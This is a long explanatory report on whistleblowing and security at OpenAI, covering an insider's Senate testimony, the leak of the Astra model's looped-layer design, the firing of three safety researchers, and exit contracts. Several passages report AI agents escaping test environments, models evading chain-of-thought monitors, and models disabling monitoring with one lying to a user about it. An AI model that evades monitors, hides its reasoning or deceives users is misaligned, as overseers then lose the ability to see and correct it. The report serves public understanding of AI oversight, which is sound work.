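Saunders left out nearly everything an attacker would need, including which systems were at fault and how anyone could have got around the controls. He also gave no dates and did not say whether anyone had reported the weaknesses or whether OpenAI had fixed them. His claim covers only his own time at the company, which had ended about seven months before he testified, so it is unclear from his testimony whether any of the weaknesses remained by then.

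This restraint matches the "Right to Warn" letter, which he had signed and attached to his testimony. Its signatories accepted that people who report risks "should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily". But his restraint also left the senators with a claim they could not check from the testimony alone. They asked him about whistleblower protection, incentives and regulation, but not about which controls had failed. Nobody from OpenAI was on the panel. The Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing page, *Oversight of AI* (2024), has his written testimony but no later answers from him.

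He said more about the causes. According to him, OpenAI had a goal it called "maintaining research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt a more secure system if it would slow researchers down or give them extra work. He also answered the common argument that caution would let China take the lead. He said that if a foreign government steals a system before its makers understand the dangers, both countries end up afraid of what the other will do with it. He did not think a country could keep a lead "without being really careful about security".

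The 2026 Reuters story partly supports him. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. They said the company kept most of its code in one shared store, so anyone with access to it could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work separately, under strict controls, and that the shared store does not contain model weights. The five people's accounts corroborate wide internal access, but not the specific claim that hundreds of engineers could have taken GPT-4.

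Aschenbrenner's account also supports him, though the two men could have formed their views together. Both worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, later made the complaint more generally, writing on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is too intense.

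OpenAI gave its fullest answer to the complaints of lax security in the same Reuters story. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said OpenAI is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and nation-states. NDTV also reports the company's statement that it has a strong approach to security under Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer. Stuckey joined in October 2024, a month after Saunders testified, so the statement is little evidence of what security was like in the period Saunders described.

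### The e-mails before the 2026 escape

DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a full reprint of a New York Times article from September 29, 2026, reports that two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. The attack on Hugging Face happened months later.

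The article refers to the two as OpenAI employees throughout and says that they were "not authorized to speak publicly", which suggests that they still worked there when it was published. If so, they were not former insiders. The newspaper withheld their names. They evidently spoke to the paper, since it attributes statements to them. Its reporters also saw the e-mails, but the article does not identify who provided them, and it may have been someone else.

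An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company was committed to safety, took every security report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security, and said OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. The article quotes no denial of the e-mails or the executives' reply. The New York Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI denies those claims.

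It is hard to know whether heeding the e-mails would have prevented the attack. Better monitoring might have caught the agents early, or it might only have recorded what they did. OpenAI's later changes, made in response to the attack and to the abilities of its upcoming Astra model, included more isolated test environments and more monitoring of models' written reasoning, so that the company could intervene sooner. The employees had asked about monitoring, so the company seems to have come to share their view of the problem.

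Three of Reuters' sources said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the environments where researchers test models, although staff often modified those tools. OpenAI says it now conducts such reviews.

Kokotajlo told the New York Times that OpenAI seemed to have had "very bad security" and sloppy training practices, and that other companies were not much better. He was by then an informed outsider. Google, Meta and Anthropic have reported that their models escaped from test environments. The number of warnings about OpenAI may reflect how many of its staff have spoken up as well as how good its security is.

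Outsiders who reported flaws to OpenAI also met resistance. In July 2026, the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, but later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. A researcher at the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, said his team's report of a different flaw went unaddressed until he contacted friends at the company and Stuckey directly. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and acknowledged it publicly without giving details. Pusateri said the company had acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers reported.

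### Timing, recipient and detail

| | Aschenbrenner | Saunders | The 2026 e-mails |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known recipient | Colleagues and company leaders, then board members | A Senate subcommittee, in open session | Top executives |
| When the public heard | June 2024, about a year after the breach | September 2024, about seven months after he resigned | September 2026, about two months after the attack |
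| What the public learned | Security was poor and a major incident had occurred | Hundreds of engineers could have taken GPT-4 | Executives had declined to slow tests over monitoring |
| Level of detail | First | Second | First |

Saunders gave the public the most specific account of what was at stake. Because he spoke in the past tense, his statement was less risky than it would have been while he worked there. Aschenbrenner and the two e-mail writers first reported their concerns internally, as companies usually ask. By their accounts, Aschenbrenner received a warning and the e-mail writers got no new safeguards. When an internal report fails in this way, the public is likely to hear of the problem only after something has gone wrong.

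Unlike the 2024 disclosures, the New York Times article reported vulnerabilities that were still open at the time of publication, a difference that matters to attackers. It cited OpenAI employees who said the company was still receiving warnings about them, but it did not say where they were. The best defence of publishing this is that OpenAI already knew about the problems and that pressure might speed up the repairs.

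### Has anyone exploited a disclosure?

There is no public evidence that an attacker has used anything that Aschenbrenner, Saunders or the New York Times disclosed. Several thefts and break-ins are publicly known, but no published account links any of them to an insider's warning.

In some cases, the warnings could not have led to the breach because they came after it. The hacker entered OpenAI's forum in 2023, before any of these warnings was public. A former Google employee, whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing confidential AI documents on behalf of China, was arrested in March 2024, before Aschenbrenner and Saunders spoke out.

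The later cases are less clear-cut. Hacktron got in with the help of an AI model made by Anthropic. In October 2026 the Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. As an employee he already had access to the building and to internal tools, so he would have had little need for information from the press. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. Later that month a security start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had broken into Anthropic's systems, which none of the disclosures were about.

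The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI kept the 2023 breach from the public for more than a year and a company may never notice a careful theft. The public statements stopped at the second level of detail, so an attacker would still have had to find a way in without help, and investigators would struggle to tell whether a warning had prompted the attacker to look for one.

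## What happened when the design of OpenAI's Astra model leaked?

On September 1, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* revealed a design that OpenAI had kept secret. The design reportedly made Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, stronger but left less of its reasoning in writing. The source of the leak is unknown. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes The Information's description of an anonymous person "with knowledge of Astra's development".

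The Astra leak is still the best-documented case of a developer's secret method becoming public, because OpenAI responded at length. Within a week of the article, OpenAI's chief scientist had responded to it and the company had published its own measurements of the problem. About a month after the article, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers following an investigation into the leak.

### Why overseers want models to write down their reasoning

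A modern reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, which researchers call its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. OpenAI released its first such model in late 2024 because writing out steps made the model better at mathematics and coding. As a by-product, the steps also help with safety, because people, or more often other AI models acting as monitors, can read them and look for signs of deception or sabotage.

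Monitorability is how well overseers can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning and actions. Actions alone are often enough, as when a model deletes a database. They are less useful when misbehaviour looks like an honest mistake. For example, if a model deliberately does badly on a safety test, its answers may look the same as those of a model that lacks the ability, but its written reasoning may show that it failed on purpose. Investigators also relied heavily on written reasoning to work out what OpenAI's agents had done in the July attack on Hugging Face.

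*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) called this opportunity "new and fragile". Its 41 authors came from several rival companies and from outside them, and included people on every side of the later dispute. Among them were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI later dismissed, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ryan Greenblatt, the outside researcher whom OpenAI's investigators reportedly came to suspect.

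In a talk that November, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) gave two reasons why reading models' reasoning works. Models have to write down their steps on difficult tasks because their architecture limits how much they can do without writing, and they are bad at keeping information out of their reasoning even when told to. He also listed ways developers could lose this advantage, including moving to designs that reason in internal numbers instead of words.

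### Layers and loops

A large language model is a stack of layers, each of which is a stage of computation. The model's internal state, a list of thousands of numbers, passes through the layers from bottom to top. The model then writes a word or part of a word, adds it to the text, and starts again from the bottom.

The blog Astral Codex Ten estimates that today's leading models have around 100 layers. Such a model does 100 layers of work between one written word and the next. If a problem needs more than that, the model has to write down an intermediate result and continue from there.

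Recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer or opaque recurrence, raises the limit by passing the model's internal state through the same layers several times before the model writes the next word. A 100-layer model can do up to 200 layers of work between two written words with two loops, and up to 1,000 with ten.

The figure is a maximum because a developer can choose to loop only some of the layers. If a model has *L* layers and runs *m* of them *k* times and the others once, it does *L* + (*k* − 1)*m* layers of work per word. In Astral Codex Ten's example, a four-layer model runs the middle two layers three times, so it does 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 layers of work per word.

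Suppose a model needs 1,000 layers of work to figure out a harmful plan. An ordinary 100-layer model needs ten passes and has to write something down between passes, so a monitor has at least nine chances to notice the plan. If the model loops every layer twice, it needs five passes and writes something down four times before it finishes. With ten loops, it could finish in a single pass without writing anything down first. Real models write far more than this minimum because one word carries little information, but they still need to write less when they do more work per word. The loop passes along a list of numbers, and researchers cannot yet read such lists reliably. They call reasoning in this form "neuralese".

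Looping layers is commercially attractive because it could lower costs. According to Understanding AI, a newsletter, a model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while needing less memory. Looping is an imperfect substitute for adding layers, because it lets the model do more processing with the knowledge it has but doesn't let it store more. Astral Codex Ten asked Fable, an Anthropic model, to estimate the gains. Fable estimated that doubling the layers by looping was worth 0.03 of a model generation, and doubling the real layers about 0.25. These figures are guesses, not measurements, so they are weak evidence for anything beyond the direction of the difference.

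Looping also takes computing power, so a developer with a fixed amount of it has to choose between doing more computation per word and processing more words. That gives companies some reason to stop at a few loops even if they don't care about monitoring.

### A published technique in a secret model

Recurrent depth was already public. flyingpenguin's *OpenAI Astra “Secret Technique” Actually a Decade Old* argues that anyone could have read about it in the research literature. But outsiders did not know that OpenAI had used it in a flagship model and judged the result good enough to sell.

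The leak also seems to have revealed that OpenAI limited its use of the method to keep the chain of thought legible, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI’s upcoming Astra model uses a looping technique* (2026), a second-hand summary of the article. The press accounts name the technique but seem to give no number of loops and no training recipe. The leak therefore reached the second level of the four-level scale, revealing that OpenAI was using the method and what the method had achieved. However, because the technique has a name and a literature, a competent rival could look up the outline of the third level.

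Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry" (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the use of the technique "potentially reckless". All three were reacting to a news report and had not examined the model.

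Pachocki answered on X the next day. He called the reporting "confused", but Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* noted that he did not deny that Astra used recurrent depth. He wrote that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring and would share more about the architecture later. He also said the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

Depth here means the number of layers a model works through between written words. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's layer count, so Astral Codex Ten supposes it is 120. Astra would then work through at most 240 layers between words. The 1,000-layer plan would take GPT-4 nine passes and Astra five, so Astra would still have to write down part of it.

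Pachocki has a good case on one point. An ordinary model with 240 layers would be just as opaque between words as a looped model of the same depth, and developers had been adding layers for years without protest. An overseer should care more about total depth than how the developer achieved it.

Pachocki's number is less reassuring about future models, because it described only OpenAI's "present frontier models", and a company that has learned to loop layers can raise the count without building a larger model each time. Outsiders also can't verify the number without knowing both architectures. When Hashim asked OpenAI for more detail, the company referred him back to Pachocki's post. Hashim also reported that some researchers objected to any step of this kind, however small, because they wanted a norm that no company gives up monitorability for performance.

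### OpenAI's own measurements

OpenAI began rolling out Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published that day, states that the model's "monitorability has decreased" compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The full report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), gives the evidence.

OpenAI had one model perform tasks while a second, the monitor, tried to answer questions about what the first had done. When the monitor could see only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning. Astra tended to write shorter chains, including more that were empty or nearly empty, and these often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, much of the gap closed, but it remained in two of the test settings.

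A monitor that could see only actions did better on Astra, but OpenAI traced some of the improvement to flaws in the comparison and, in one test, to Astra being worse than Sol at hiding what it had done.

Astra could also do much more without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside study, estimated the length of task that Astra could complete half the time without writing any steps, measured by how long the task would take a human. The estimate was probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour, although the tests were nearly too easy for Astra. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra's figure at 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

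Korbak's second reason had also weakened. OpenAI tested how well models obey instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. Overseers want a low score, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to disguise it. Among reasoning chains of similar, moderate length, Astra obeyed 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5.

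OpenAI reported that Astra could evade its monitors in some tests. Most of the evidence for this came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to try. The company found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and its other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. OpenAI concluded that the model was safe to release.

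It is disputed how much of this is due to the loops. OpenAI wrote that it was "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. That statement does not cover Astra's greater ability to work without writing, which more layers of work per word would be expected to produce. OpenAI found that the two increases occurred together. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay of September 6, Pachocki (2026) explained the greater ability to work without writing differently, saying that better initial training makes models smarter even when they write nothing. He listed two other reasons why monitoring was getting harder, and did not list architecture. Models mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers must supervise, and they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.

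Understanding AI accepted that smarter models may simply write less, but thought that looping had probably contributed. Testing this would require comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without loops. OpenAI may have done so, but the public figures compare Astra with older models that differ in many ways.

### Would OpenAI have said this without the leak?

OpenAI probably would have reported the decline in monitorability even without the leak. It had already published monitorability tests for GPT-5.6, so leaving them out for Astra would have been conspicuous. The measurements fill a long section of the system card and are too extensive to have been produced in two days. OpenAI had also promised the card in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on the same day as the leak, before it could have reacted much to the article.

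That post is also the best evidence on the other side. In it, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to be transparent about the remaining risks, and presented chain-of-thought monitoring as an added protection for Astra. It did not mention the new design, or that this kind of monitoring worked less well on the new model. In an earlier post, from August, OpenAI had also listed monitors that read Astra's reasoning among its safeguards. Neither post gave readers a reason to think the safeguard was weakening.

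The leak may have affected how prominently OpenAI reported the decline two days later. The company listed it fifth among the seven main points at the top of the card. The sentence about architecture also seems to be a response to The Information, though a careful team might have written it anyway.

Nothing OpenAI published before September 1 suggests that it was about to reveal the loops in Astra's design, and Pachocki gave his factor of two only in reply to the report. Without the leak, the public would probably have learned in September that Astra was harder to monitor, but not that OpenAI's choice of architecture might be one of the causes.

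### Scrutiny, and a signal to rivals

The leak let outsiders ask about that choice before the model was on sale. Within days OpenAI gave a rough bound on Astra's depth, and its chief scientist wrote publicly that he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorable architectures". In the system card, the company also promised not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It did not say what the limit was. Outsiders can now hold OpenAI to these statements, although nobody can prove that it would have withheld them without the leak.

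Rivals also learned from the leak that a leading company had shipped a model with recurrent depth. They could already read about the technique, but knowing that it had shipped was much more useful than a published idea that might fail at scale. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. According to Shopifreaks, researchers inside OpenAI also worried that competitors would not respect the company's cap.

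The three dismissed researchers thought the leak had done harm. In their open letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that the article "undermined our own work on cross-company limits" on architectures that nobody can monitor. They did not explain how. The article may have made companies less willing to accept such limits, because a company gives up little by forswearing an unproven idea but gives up a known advantage once a competitor has made the idea work. It may also have suggested that OpenAI had already crossed the line that its own staff were asking others to respect. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a LessWrong post, interprets Pachocki's quick reply as an attempt to correct misunderstandings that could have set off a race to adopt such architectures.

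The signal may have been weaker than it looks, because staff at AI companies had already been discussing more opaque designs during the summer, according to Hindustan Times' reprint of the Wall Street Journal's account. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni had posted a link to it in an OpenAI discussion channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Competitors who followed these discussions could have guessed that somebody was close to using the technique, though not that it was in Astra.

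Outsiders can't easily tell whether other developers then copied OpenAI. A developer that adds loops need not announce them, and Astral Codex Ten notes that a rival could reach the same depth with ordinary layers without anyone noticing. The best outward sign is a sudden rise in what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. In one independent test cited by Understanding AI, Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task this way were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. This suggests that Anthropic's public model had not made the same jump by then. A later jump by a competitor would hint at copying, but better training could also produce one. Even an outside evaluator working inside a company may not be able to find out, since Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes model architecture.

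### Phones and disappearing messages

Within weeks of the article, an OpenAI official told staff the company was investigating the leak. Security staff called Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, into meetings and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected them of passing information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see Signal messages with him.

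The investigators found on the phones that some of the researchers had set Signal to delete messages automatically after a set time. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on October 1, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to the same day.

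Korbak's contact with Greenblatt was partly official. METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had let investigate the Hugging Face attack, hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' records. OpenAI had named Korbak to the team working with METR, and Korbak said that he communicated with Greenblatt through both OpenAI's messaging system and Signal. OpenAI staff had disagreed about how much METR should see. According to the company, Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, wanted to keep intellectual property away from outside groups. Korbak had argued internally that METR might get too little access.

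Greenblatt told the Wall Street Journal he was not behind any leak of OpenAI's secrets to The Information. He said he takes confidentiality seriously and does not pass such material to journalists. Redwood, his employer at the time, and METR, which has since hired him, also said they take confidentiality seriously. OpenAI has published no evidence against him.

The use of disappearing messages is weak evidence for or against a leak. Korbak called them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and they do limit what a thief can learn from a stolen phone. But they also prevent an employer looking for a leak from checking what its staff told an outsider, so it can't tell an innocent conversation from a guilty one.

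### Three accounts and OpenAI's replies

The researchers described their dismissals in posts on October 8 and later to the Wall Street Journal. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) and Understanding AI quote the posts. OpenAI responded through spokespeople and in a public statement. It also alleged a pattern of misconduct with several violations in a comment to Fortune, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

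| | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow rules that were still taking shape | It had not approved Signal, but Signal was not the sole reason for the dismissals |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety groups, which he took to imply that he had leaked secrets | He never shared company secrets, removed sensitive details from documents and had permission to talk to Greenblatt | The same comment about Signal |
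| Wang | She accessed an executive's e-mail | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and left it in place after she asked to lose it; she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes | It had no problem with the access itself |

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed all three after an internal investigation, that Korbak used Signal for work, and that Wang had access to an executive's mailbox. OpenAI also accepts that the three had argued for more safety measures. Its research leaders wrote that they had "championed their voices".

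OpenAI and the researchers disagree about whether the three broke the rules and whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says its policies were clear. The researchers say OpenAI was still making policy for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, and that they kept to the norms of the time. Both could be partly right if OpenAI's general policy on secrets was clear but it was unclear how the policy applied to invited investigators.

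The researchers and OpenAI also disagree about why they were fired. Korbak believes that OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models. Balesni wrote that the three had put safety above the company's near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI denies that safety concerns played any part. After the Wall Street Journal published its later account, Balesni sounded less certain. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that he partly wished the cause had been only "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

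OpenAI has not publicly said what information it says they mishandled, or who received it. In its October 9 statement, reproduced by Financial Express, the company alleged a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" without giving details. Its comment on Wang makes her case especially unclear. If the access itself was not the problem, OpenAI presumably objected to something she did with it, but it has not said what. She denies sharing the message with anyone.

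OpenAI has not publicly accused any of the three of being The Information's source. It could have dismissed them for unrelated conduct that it discovered while investigating the leak. That would be consistent with OpenAI's statements and with the three's denials that they leaked, but not with their claim that they followed the rules.

An employer can benefit from staying silent about a dismissal whether its reasons were good or bad. Understanding AI argues that OpenAI would have strong incentives not to admit to retaliation. Mowshowitz accepts on his blog that there may be legal, ethical and practical obstacles to explaining a justified dismissal. He also recalls that OpenAI gave Aschenbrenner a specific reason, by Aschenbrenner's account, and that doing so made the company look worse. The three researchers also have an incentive to say they were dismissed for speaking up, since that would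 damage their careers less than a dismissal for mishandling secrets.

### The open letter

The four-page letter of October 8 was itself a disclosure by former insiders. Korbak, Balesni and Wang also asked OpenAI to circulate the letter among its staff.

The three revealed that, at OpenAI, Korbak had helped look for the root cause of the drop in monitorability "in Astra-class models" and Balesni had been working on commitments between companies to preserve monitorability. Balesni had discussed this work with board members and top executives, and understood that they supported it. The three also mentioned a rumour about a "board-level memo" that someone had shared. They wrote that OpenAI had never raised it with them and that they believed the assumption behind it was mistaken.

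They withheld almost everything that a rival or an attacker would want. They did not say what had caused the drop, describe Astra's architecture or set out the terms of the proposed commitments. They called the new architectures in The Information's report "supposed", so they did not confirm the report. Most of what they revealed was at the first level of detail. Korbak, at least, presumably knew much more, having worked on the cause of the drop.

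The researchers ended the letter with three requests. First, they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place independent evaluators inside the company, and not to use the dismissals as an excuse to back out. Second, they asked it to preserve monitorability. Third, they asked it to reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, with clear rules for working with safety organisations.

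OpenAI said it agreed, but its answer on monitorability was narrower than the request. The researchers wrote that, as long as developers rely on monitoring for safety, OpenAI and its competitors "should not move forward with developments that further decrease monitorability". OpenAI replied that preserving it "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", but did not say what it would do if its rivals refused. The system card is also more permissive than the letter, allowing monitorability to decline further, up to an unstated limit.

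The researchers' fear for the outside evaluators has not come true so far, at least not fully. Later in October, OpenAI announced it had run a pilot with METR and Redwood staff inside the company, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. The effect on staff is harder to judge. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. His evidence is second-hand, but people afraid to speak would be unlikely to confirm it publicly.

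OpenAI has since disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems during a task. In one of them, The Hans India reports, Astra also lied to the user about it. Disabling a monitor and leaving reasoning unwritten both reduce what overseers can see, though they are different failures.

No lawsuit or settlement seems to have become public, and whether whistleblower law would protect the three is untested.

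## What do employment and exit contracts stop a former employee from saying?

Contracts restrict what former employees of an AI developer can say in two main ways. A confidentiality agreement, also called a nondisclosure agreement, bars them from revealing the employer's non-public information. A non-disparagement clause bars them from criticising the employer, even when the criticism reveals nothing secret. Other terms don't mention speech but can cause a person who speaks to lose money, especially terms that control the person's shares.

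OpenAI combined all of these until May 2024, when the news site Vox obtained and published its exit documents. The documents that OpenAI (2024) prepared for one departing employee were a letter confirming the resignation and a contract called a General Release.

### The agreement signed on joining

OpenAI's staff accept a duty of confidentiality when they start work, in a Confidential Information and Invention Assignment Agreement. The duty continues after they leave, and the 2024 release restates it. It covers trade secrets, data and know-how, as well as "operational procedures, staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies". The information has to be confidential in nature, so a former employee can repeat what OpenAI has already published. But the list covers almost any unpublished fact about how the company organised a test.

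The duty of confidentiality has no end date. A former employee needs the chief operating officer's written consent to disclose anything it covers, and must return all company documents. Under the release, if OpenAI proved a breach, it could claim damages and legal costs, seek an order to stop the disclosure, and take back the shares the employee had kept.

### The exit release

A release of claims is a promise not to sue. Under OpenAI's version, departing employees gave up nearly every claim arising from the job, including whistleblowing and retaliation claims, except those the law does not allow anyone to waive. Employers often offer severance pay in return for such a promise, but OpenAI offered only to let employees keep their vested shares, meaning shares they had already earned by working there long enough.

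The release also contained promises its name doesn't suggest, including a non-disparagement clause. This clause forbade "disparaging" and "derogatory" statements as well as defamatory ones, so a true statement could break it. It protected OpenAI and its officers, directors, investors and lawyers. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, the Vox article that broke the story, described it as a ban on criticism for the rest of the employee's life. The contract does not use those words, but it sets no end date, which has the same effect.

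The clause covered only statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and a lawyer could argue that this excluded careful technical criticism meant to make a model safer. But the penalties were the same as for revealing a secret, and few people would want to risk most of their savings to test that argument.

Another clause required the employee to keep the terms of the release secret "now and forever". The employee could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant, a spouse or partner, parents and children, but was liable if any of them passed the information on. Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. The published text covers only the terms and the settlement amount, but a former employee could hardly explain their silence without revealing a term. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee was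 content or was bound by contract to stay quiet.

Some former staff later tried to get around this problem with "canaries". A canary is a person's public statement that they are not under a secret agreement, which they take down if they sign one. The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* collected these statements. Several people said they had never signed OpenAI's clause, and Beth Barnes, the head of research at METR, said the company had recently released her from it.

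The release did allow former employees to file complaints with government agencies and give them information, but they gave up any right to money from OpenAI that might result. Statutes also limit what such contracts can forbid.

### Vested shares and permission to sell them

OpenAI was private, so its staff could not sell their equity on the stock market and had to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company organises from time to time. They could not count on dividends in the meantime. The agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), a holding company for OpenAI equity, warns that the business may never make a profit and can reinvest whatever it earns.

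According to Vox, the holding company's documents let OpenAI cancel former employees' vested shares if they did not sign a release within 60 days. The documents also let OpenAI reduce the vested shares of anyone it had dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion", and decide who could take part in a tender offer.

The power over tender offers may have been the most useful of the three, because OpenAI could let a critic keep their shares and still prevent the critic from selling them for years.

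### Arbitration, notice and competition

The 2024 release required disputes about its terms to go to a private arbitrator in San Francisco instead of a public court, and the arbitrator's decision was final. The two sides would split the arbitrator's fees, and the loser would normally pay the winner's lawyers. Either side could still ask a court for an urgent order, for example to stop a publication.

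Job applicants accept OpenAI's undated *Arbitration Agreement* by submitting an application. If OpenAI hires them, the agreement also covers later disputes about trade secrets, whistleblowing and retaliation, even after they leave. Its cost terms are more favorable to employees than those of the 2024 release, since OpenAI pays most of the cost of the arbitration itself. But employees have to bring their claims individually, and one employee's win isn't binding in another's case.

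Neither agreement stops anyone from reporting to a government agency. Arbitration mainly limits what the public learns, because it usually leaves no public court file. If the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 had accepted an agreement like this one, they could be pursuing a claim without a public lawsuit.

Notice periods and non-compete clauses mostly restrict where people work. Staff serving a notice period are still employees, so the company can discipline them for speaking. A non-compete clause keeps them from joining a rival for a time. Both give inside knowledge time to go out of date, which is the aim when the knowledge is a training recipe but also makes a safety warning less useful.

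Under OpenAI's exit letter, employees who gave at least 72 hours' notice would receive their final pay on their last day. The release lists "non-competition" among the obligations an employee must not breach, but none of its own paragraphs forbids working for a competitor. It does forbid interfering with OpenAI's relationships with its staff, suppliers and investors, again with no end date. A former employee who urged colleagues to resign over safety might have broken that term without criticising the company in public. One person quoted in the canaries post had a "way more normal and time-bounded" clause against recruiting staff from Alphabet, Google's parent company.

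### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an exit contract when he left OpenAI in April 2024. Sayidali and colleagues put the value of his vested shares at nearly $2 million, and he estimated that they made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. He wrote at the time that he was not yet sure what criticism he would want to make. The confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still bound him.

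Most of the others signed, according to Vox. The exit letter gave employees 60 days to sign a release, but the release expired after seven days. When one former employee asked for another week to review the documents, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another, who asked for two more weeks, got an e-mail warning that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested shares was "egregious and unusual".

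One man declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new documents that threatened instead to exclude him from future tender offers if he did not sign. This would have let OpenAI keep its leverage while truthfully saying that it had not cancelled his shares.

Piper's article appeared on May 17. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

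Sam Altman apologised the next day. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Vox's second article, published within a week of the first, cast doubt on these accounts. Kwon had signed the letter that made vested shares conditional on a release. Altman had signed the holding company's documents in April 2023, so he had the chance to read every clause, though his signature does not prove that he did. Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly. Kwon said that the company was sorry for the distress it had caused and was working to fix the problem.

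The dispute over what Altman knew continued in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices and how involved he was in them. His allegation contradicts Altman's public statement. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason to treat his account with caution.

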